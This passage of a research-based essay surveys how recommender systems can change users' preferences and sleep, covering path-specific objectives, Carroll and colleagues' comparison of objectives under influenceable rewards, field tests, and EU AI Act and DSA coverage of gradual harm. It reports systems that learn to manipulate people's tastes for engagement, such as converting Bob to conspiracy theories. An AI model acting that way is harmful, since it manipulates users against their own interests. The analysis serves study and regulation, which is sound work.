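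Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a more general version. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and easy to harm by deliberate action, and suggest political beliefs as an example. A system should get credit for everything its actions achieve, except what they achieve by changing the delicate part. If *a* is the feed the app is considering, *ā* is some default feed, and *Z* stands for Ruth's preferences, then

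ordinary score = viewing of *a*, given *Z*(*a*)

path-specific score = viewing of *a*, given *Z*(*ā*)

The second score is how much Ruth would watch the new feed if her preferences had developed as they would have under the default. For the default, designers can simulate a feed they trust, assume a rule for how tastes usually develop, or hold preferences where they are. With a random feed as the default, the motorbike feed scores 30 and the language feed scores 45. If preferences are held at their October values instead, the motorbike feed still scores 30 and the language feed scores 50.

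In an example from the paper, a simulated agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes them. One with a path-specific score takes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person falls in for some other reason, though, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, the app would start showing Ruth motorbike films if a friend got her interested in motorbikes, or if the app itself had created the interest by accident.

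Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' preferences drifted more slowly under all three kinds of default, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. They still drifted because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster. Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving competing copies of the recommender between groups of users, so that a copy would not benefit from changes it had caused. In this test, moving the copies reduced drift at first but eventually increased it, because it also made the recommender more accurate.

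Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if accidental changes are unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it seems hard to prove. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. The later experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because switching on the algorithm shifted several political opinions within seven weeks, whether or not those shifts served the algorithm's objective.

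Neither method would necessarily have saved Ruth's Portuguese class, because protecting people's preferences does not prevent spillovers that work through sleep and time. Suppose that even in October, a tired Ruth would watch a long film to the end if it appeared at eleven. A system scored on her October preferences would show it to her. It would have no incentive to change her tastes, but she would still go to bed too late and miss class on Tuesday.

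### Asking first

Ashton and Franklin propose that the system predict how a recommendation is likely to change someone, and ask for permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's contents before they watch it. They also suggest that systems tell people what they have inferred. If an app has concluded that someone loves 1970s musicals, it could list the films it based this on. The user might reply that her mother had been staying with her, and the system would treat those viewings as an anomaly.

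In October, the app could tell Ruth that by spring, people with her viewing pattern are usually watching mostly motorbike films and hardly any language videos. She could refuse the change, and someone who wanted a new hobby could accept it. This is the only one of the four proposals that treats those two people differently.

The request would have to cover the whole period, since agreeing to each film is not the same as agreeing to the overall change. But forecasts of one person's tastes several months ahead will often be wrong. Suppose one user in a hundred is heading for a change they would reject, and the system detects 80% of these people but wrongly warns 5% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would correctly warn 80 and wrongly warn 495. About six in seven warnings would be false alarms, so many people would soon learn to tap "yes" without reading.

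Ashton and Franklin have not tested the idea, and a system that had already altered people's meta-preferences could get their permission honestly.

### Whose preferences should count?

All four proposals require a choice about which version of a person judges the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied that choice directly in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard models of a learning system contain a set of situations, a set of actions, and one fixed rule for how good each outcome is. Their model has a separate rule for each state of mind the person could be in, and the system's actions can move the person from one state of mind to another. They compared eight possible objectives for such a system. The table applies them to Ruth.

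| Objective | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each evening's Ruth judges that evening | Rewards the system for making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Ruth at the end judges the whole period | Rewards this even more, since her earlier views don't count |
| Initial reward | The October Ruth judges the whole period | Can hold her to old wishes |
| Natural shifts reward | Ruth as she would have become without the system | Cannot help her do better than that, and can still influence her badly |
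| Constrained real-time reward | Each evening's Ruth, but the system may not alter how her preferences develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Tonight's Ruth judges tonight only | Makes the system less capable, and still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of Ruth that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Ruth that the system could produce, none of whom may do worse than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

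Recommenders that learn to maximise long-term engagement roughly optimise real-time reward. In the paper's example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first one he sees scores −100 because he hates it, but it also converts him, so each later one scores +100. The total after *n* steps is 100(*n* − 2). If leaving him alone scores zero, converting him scores higher from the third step.

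Carroll and colleagues prove a similar, more general result. If a person has two possible sets of preferences, cannot change back, and would produce a higher average reward in the long run with the new set, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing the person. Suppose it takes 30 nights to change Ruth's tastes, and each night she watches 30 minutes of motorbike films instead of 50 minutes of language videos. The app loses 600 minutes of viewing, then gains 30 minutes a night and makes up the loss in 20 nights. A system that counts one month of viewing would leave her alone, but one that counts six months would change her.

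Having the system plan over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click tonight but makes users trust the platform less later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored planning over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

Optimising for initial reward can also go wrong, although it sounds safer. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system optimising for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the same objective would keep him one, even if he later had doubts.

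ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is the most cautious option. It requires that every version of the person does at least as well as if the system did nothing. The system may still influence people, but any of their possible selves can veto the influence, including the boy from the strict sect who wants no outside book to change his mind. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes this test. If no useful action passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

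These are toy examples, and the model assumes that designers already know every possible set of preferences and how each action would alter them. Real designers know far less, which makes the negative result stronger. The model also cannot directly represent a preference about how one's own preferences change, which Ashton and Franklin consider essential. For example, the numbers for Bob could equally describe a man who hates his first run and loves the later ones. Most people would welcome the runner's change and object to Bob's, but the scores are identical, so the difference must come from information that the model leaves out.

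*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Carroll, Ashton and Franklin with Tan Zhi-Xuan, argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for a general-purpose assistant. A system could try to work out what Ruth would want if she were better informed, for example about how tired the films would make her. That does not help if the October Ruth and the summer Ruth are both well informed and still disagree. The paper proposes training assistants to meet people's standards for a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit that it may not know what someone wants, avoid ranking options that are hard to compare, and let people's values change without manipulating them.

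If Ruth asked a chatbot of this kind whether to enrol again in January, it might remind her why she had started Portuguese, mention that tiredness could be affecting her view, and leave the decision to her. That seems better than flattering her and drafting a message to her teacher. But according to the paper, society will still have to decide collectively which kinds of influence are acceptable. Users' ratings would be a poor guide, because people often approved of conversations with Claude that risked distorting their beliefs or values. The proposal also suits chatbots better than feeds. Ruth never asked her feed for advice about Portuguese, so it never had a chance to set out her options.

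### Tests on real users

Published field tests of these proposals are hard to find, but platforms already run experiments that could be adapted to test them. Netflix periodically withholds improvements to its recommender from a small share of subscribers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* describes one such test, which covered about 8.6 million people for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements led people to watch more, rely more on recommendations, and shift their viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles.

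The test was not designed to detect changes in taste. Netflix compared what the two groups watched while they were seeing different recommendations, and that difference could explain the result even if nobody's preferences had changed. To check whether preferences had changed, Netflix could give both groups the same recommendations for a few weeks afterwards, without using data from the test, and ask them what they wanted to watch. Even then, it would learn only about the effects of recent improvements to the recommender, since both groups had a modern one throughout.

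User controls are easier to test. *Beyond Centralization* (2026) reports a 53-day trial in which people could switch between standard recommendations and a more varied selection, adjust other settings, and block items they disliked. They changed settings 248 times, blocked recommendations at least 79 times, and rated their satisfaction 3.93 out of 5 on average. They clicked on 65.4% of standard recommendations and 62.1% of the more varied ones, but clicks are a poor way to judge a setting that someone might choose in order to resist their usual habits. The trial shows that people will use controls, but it did not test whether the controls helped them avoid changes they didn't want.

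A warning or a control can also affect the recommender, which learns from how people react to it. Luo and colleagues found that sleep reminders increased late-night use, and they conclude that platforms should judge such measures by their long-term effects on the whole system. A consent notice would need the same kind of test, because if people who accept a change then watch more, the recommender might learn to favour whatever leads people to accept.

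### Detecting effects outside the app

None of these experiments could have detected that Ruth was missing her class. Detecting that, or effects on jobs or health, would take a long randomised trial linked to records from outside the app. The platform would also have to record both everything it showed people and what they watched.

Before the experiment, participants would say what they wanted from the next year and which changes they would welcome. Otherwise, nobody could later distinguish Ruth from someone who had been hoping to drop the class. The researchers would also have to stay in touch with people who deleted the app, because if a feed harms some people so much that they leave, an analysis of only the remaining users could make it look harmless.

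Besides class registers and sleep trackers, the outside records would have to include all phone use, to show whether extra viewing replaced time on other apps or added to total screen time. Short surveys of the people participants live with might reveal harms like Callum's broken nights.

Few people would agree to share all this. Suppose 20% of evening students normally drop out and one feed raises this to 22%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 6,500 students in each group. If 2% of those invited agreed to link their records, the platform would have to invite 325,000 students per group. Those who agreed might also be unusually organised or worried about their phones.

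Collecting such data would also create a risk. An app with data on Ruth's class, her bedtime and her hopes for the year could avoid disrupting them, but it could also use the data to keep her watching. An independent research body could hold the linked records and give the company only the averages for each group. Those averages would be enough to show that late films were causing people to drop out of evening classes, though not whether they had caused Ruth to drop out of hers.

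## Does the law cover harm that builds up from small influences?

Even if linked records showed that late films make people drop out of evening classes, a regulator could act only if the law treated the result as a harm. Franklin and his co-authors raised this problem in the debate over the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets conditions on others according to their risk. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The bans have been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

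### From subliminal messages to manipulation

Article 5 of the Act lists the banned practices, which in the 2021 draft included "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". The Commission's example was an inaudible sound that kept lorry drivers driving longer than was safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, thought such examples bordered on the fantastical. They also objected that harm can build up even when no single event is serious enough to count. They pointed to domestic abuse law, which increasingly considers patterns of control as well as separate assaults.

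The draft would hardly have covered Ruth's feed, because she could read the title of every film. Cohen (2023) argued in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* that the draft focused on the wrong danger. In her view, the main danger is that a system can find and exploit one person's weaknesses, even with material that everyone can see.

| | Draft of April 2021 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
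| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Effect on behaviour | The system uses the technique "in order to" materially distort behaviour | Material distortion is the objective or the effect, and it appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, with no limit to those two kinds |
| Who suffers it | The person or another person | The person, another person or a group |
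| Separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people | Vulnerable because of age or disability | Vulnerable because of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |

The adopted text is broader in most respects, but it now requires the harm to be significant and the technique to impair an informed decision.

### What Franklin and his co-authors asked for

Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques in June 2023. In *Regulating AI*, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann attribute the amendments partly to critics of the draft, including Franklin and his co-authors. The first five requests in the table come from the OECD article, and the last comes from *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, by Franklin, Gorman and Philip Moreira Tomei.

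| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Cover techniques that are not subliminal | Met |
| Regulate experiments that materially change behaviour without informed consent | Mostly not met: the Act requires consent for some real-world tests, but not for a platform's routine comparisons of two feeds |
| Audit systems for sludge | Not part of Article 5 |
| Treat measurable psychological differences as vulnerabilities | Partly met: Parliament's version mentioned personality traits and the adopted text does not, but the general ban can cover personalised manipulation |
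| Count lost time and lost autonomy as harms | Not met |
| Protect preferences as well as behaviour | Not met in the wording of the ban |

The Act protects autonomy as part of its test for manipulation, but it doesn't count the loss of autonomy as a harm. A regulator has to show both that a system impaired someone's ability to decide and that significant harm followed. If Ruth lost two hours every evening but kept her health, her job and her money, the ban would probably not help her.

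Franklin and his colleagues made the request about preferences because they feared that a ban concerned only with behaviour would miss delayed effects. For example, an app might give a seventeen-year-old a taste for betting that does not change what he does until he is old enough to open an account. The Commission has since narrowed this gap by interpreting the ban to cover harm that has not yet happened but is reasonably likely. The ban still does not cover a change in what someone wants if it never affects what they do.

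### Accumulated harm in the Commission's guidelines

The Act recognises gradual harm in Recital 29, which includes harms "that may be accumulated over time". Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles. They help courts to interpret the law but do not create separate duties.

In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines interpreting Article 5. The Commission notes that psychological harm may build up unnoticed and have severe, lasting consequences. To judge whether harm is significant, it considers the cumulative effects of several actions, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. Short-lived effects may count for less "unless they occur frequently". One of its examples is addictive design that leads to anxiety or depression and then to insomnia.

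The ban can also apply when a company doesn't intend harm. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they lead to better ratings, and the ban can apply even if nobody wanted the system to learn them. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions.

The guidelines also define subliminal techniques broadly, covering cases where a person is unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and values. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had recommended a definition with almost the same three parts. However, most of the Commission's examples are still things like images that flash too quickly to notice.

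The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also wants regulators to read the bans narrowly, because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

### Two years of late films

Suppose Ruth lives in Dublin, where the Act applies, and the late films continue for two years. She loses an hour of sleep on most nights, develops insomnia that needs treatment and has to work fewer hours. A regulator could easily show that the company had put an AI system into use. It would then have to prove that the system used a banned technique, that the technique materially distorted her behaviour, and that this distortion caused significant harm.

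The company would probably reply that it only recommended films. Under the guidelines, personalised recommendations count as lawful persuasion if they rest on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. They become manipulative if they exploit, for example, biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation, which could include being tired at eleven at night. If the feed was scored on Ruth's viewing over six months and had learned that tired people keep watching, its effect on her would be hard to dismiss as incidental.

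Distortion may be difficult to establish. The Commission says an informed decision requires some understanding of how the system may affect one's behaviour, which Ruth never had. But her ability to make an informed decision must have been substantially impaired, and on any one night the impairment was slight. The Commission explicitly adds up small effects when it assesses harm, but it gives no similar instruction for assessing impairment. A regulator could reasonably treat two years of viewing as a single course of behaviour. The company would answer that Ruth made several hundred separate decisions, each under a minor influence.

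Insomnia that needs treatment could well be significant harm, but losing a Portuguese class almost certainly would not be. The result might be different if Ruth were fourteen. The separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people does not require proof that a system impaired an informed decision, and the Commission recommends a precautionary approach when children are at risk. It gives the example of an addictive game, whose possible consequences include lost sleep, poor results at school and social difficulties.

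The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the conditions set a high threshold and are in part very subjective. For an adult like Ruth, the causal link would be the hardest to prove.

### Proving what caused the harm

Ruth might have slept badly for other reasons, such as a new manager, a noisy street or a bereavement, and almost everyone goes through something like this over two years. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee or control. Its example is someone who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life.

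A large experiment could solve this problem for a group without solving it for Ruth. Suppose that 12% of people with the usual feed develop insomnia within two years, compared with 10% of people whose feed stops promoting long films at night. If the usual feed protects nobody from insomnia, it causes two of every twelve cases among its users. The chance that it caused any particular user's insomnia is then

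(12 − 10)/12 = 1/6

An Irish court hearing a claim for damages would normally ask whether the feed was more likely than not to have caused the harm. Ruth would lose on these figures alone. The feed would have to raise the rate of insomnia above 20% for a typical sufferer to win. Yet the increase from 10% to 12% means 20,000 extra people with insomnia among a million users.

Article 5 is better suited to this kind of evidence, because a regulator may act when significant harm is "reasonably likely". A trial with about 3,800 people in each group could reliably detect an increase of one case per fifty users. But the guidelines give no percentage for "reasonably likely", so a company could still dispute whether that increase is enough.

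A British inquest asked instead whether online material had contributed to a death. Molly Russell, who was fourteen, died in 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about depression and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. The platforms' algorithms had selected some of it without her asking. In 2022 the coroner concluded that such material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". Franklin and his co-authors overstate this in the OECD article when they write that the coroner held the algorithms responsible. The coroner also named her depressive illness, and an inquest cannot decide who is legally liable. Still, asking about contribution suits gradual harm, which usually has several causes. Ruth's feed could have contributed to her insomnia even if her new manager had too.

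### The rules in December 2026

National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, enforce Article 5. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, left the ban on manipulation in place. It postponed duties for many high-risk systems and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists two additions to Article 5, which raise the number of banned practices from eight to ten. The additions took effect on 2 December, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). They concern sexual images, including AI-generated material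 showing child abuse, and do not address gradual influence.

Addictive design also falls under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including serious harm to physical and mental well-being. A regulator can act without first identifying a victim. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for tasks such as watching videos. It was concerned that the rewards could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok agreed to withdraw the scheme from the EU, and that August the Commission made the commitment binding.

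This approach would suit Ruth's case better than Article 5, because the Commission could require changes to a feed without proving what caused one person's insomnia. But the duty applies only to the largest platforms, and its effectiveness depends heavily on how well they assess their own risks.

### Small harms to many people

Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argued in April 2026 that EU law still has a gap: it does not cover lawful design choices that barely affect any one person but could change a whole population's behaviour. It found that the Digital Services Act sets no threshold for acting on such cumulative effects, and that no authority has a clear duty to deal with them. It expects the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law, to focus on protecting individual consumers and so leave most of the gap open.

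Harm can accumulate in one person over time, as Ruth's insomnia did, or across many people who each lose very little. The AI Act can cover the first kind, at least in principle, but the second is much harder to fit into it. Suppose a feed makes a million people lose ten minutes of sleep a night. That adds up to about 167,000 hours, but perhaps nobody becomes ill. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant to whether harm is significant, yet it also insists that the effects on individuals be material and significant.

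Kommerskollegium compares this with the history of EU chemicals law. Early rules dealt with particular substances and hazards, and later ones took more account of combined exposure to many chemicals. The comparison is helpful but limited, because regulators can measure a chemical in someone's blood but have no equivalent test for exposure to a feed.

The agency wants regulators to spell out how platforms should assess their influence on behaviour, to apply Article 5 consistently, and to get better access to platforms' data. It does not propose a new law. It considers it settled that this influence has measurable effects, and thinks the remaining question is whether they are large and persistent enough to justify regulation.
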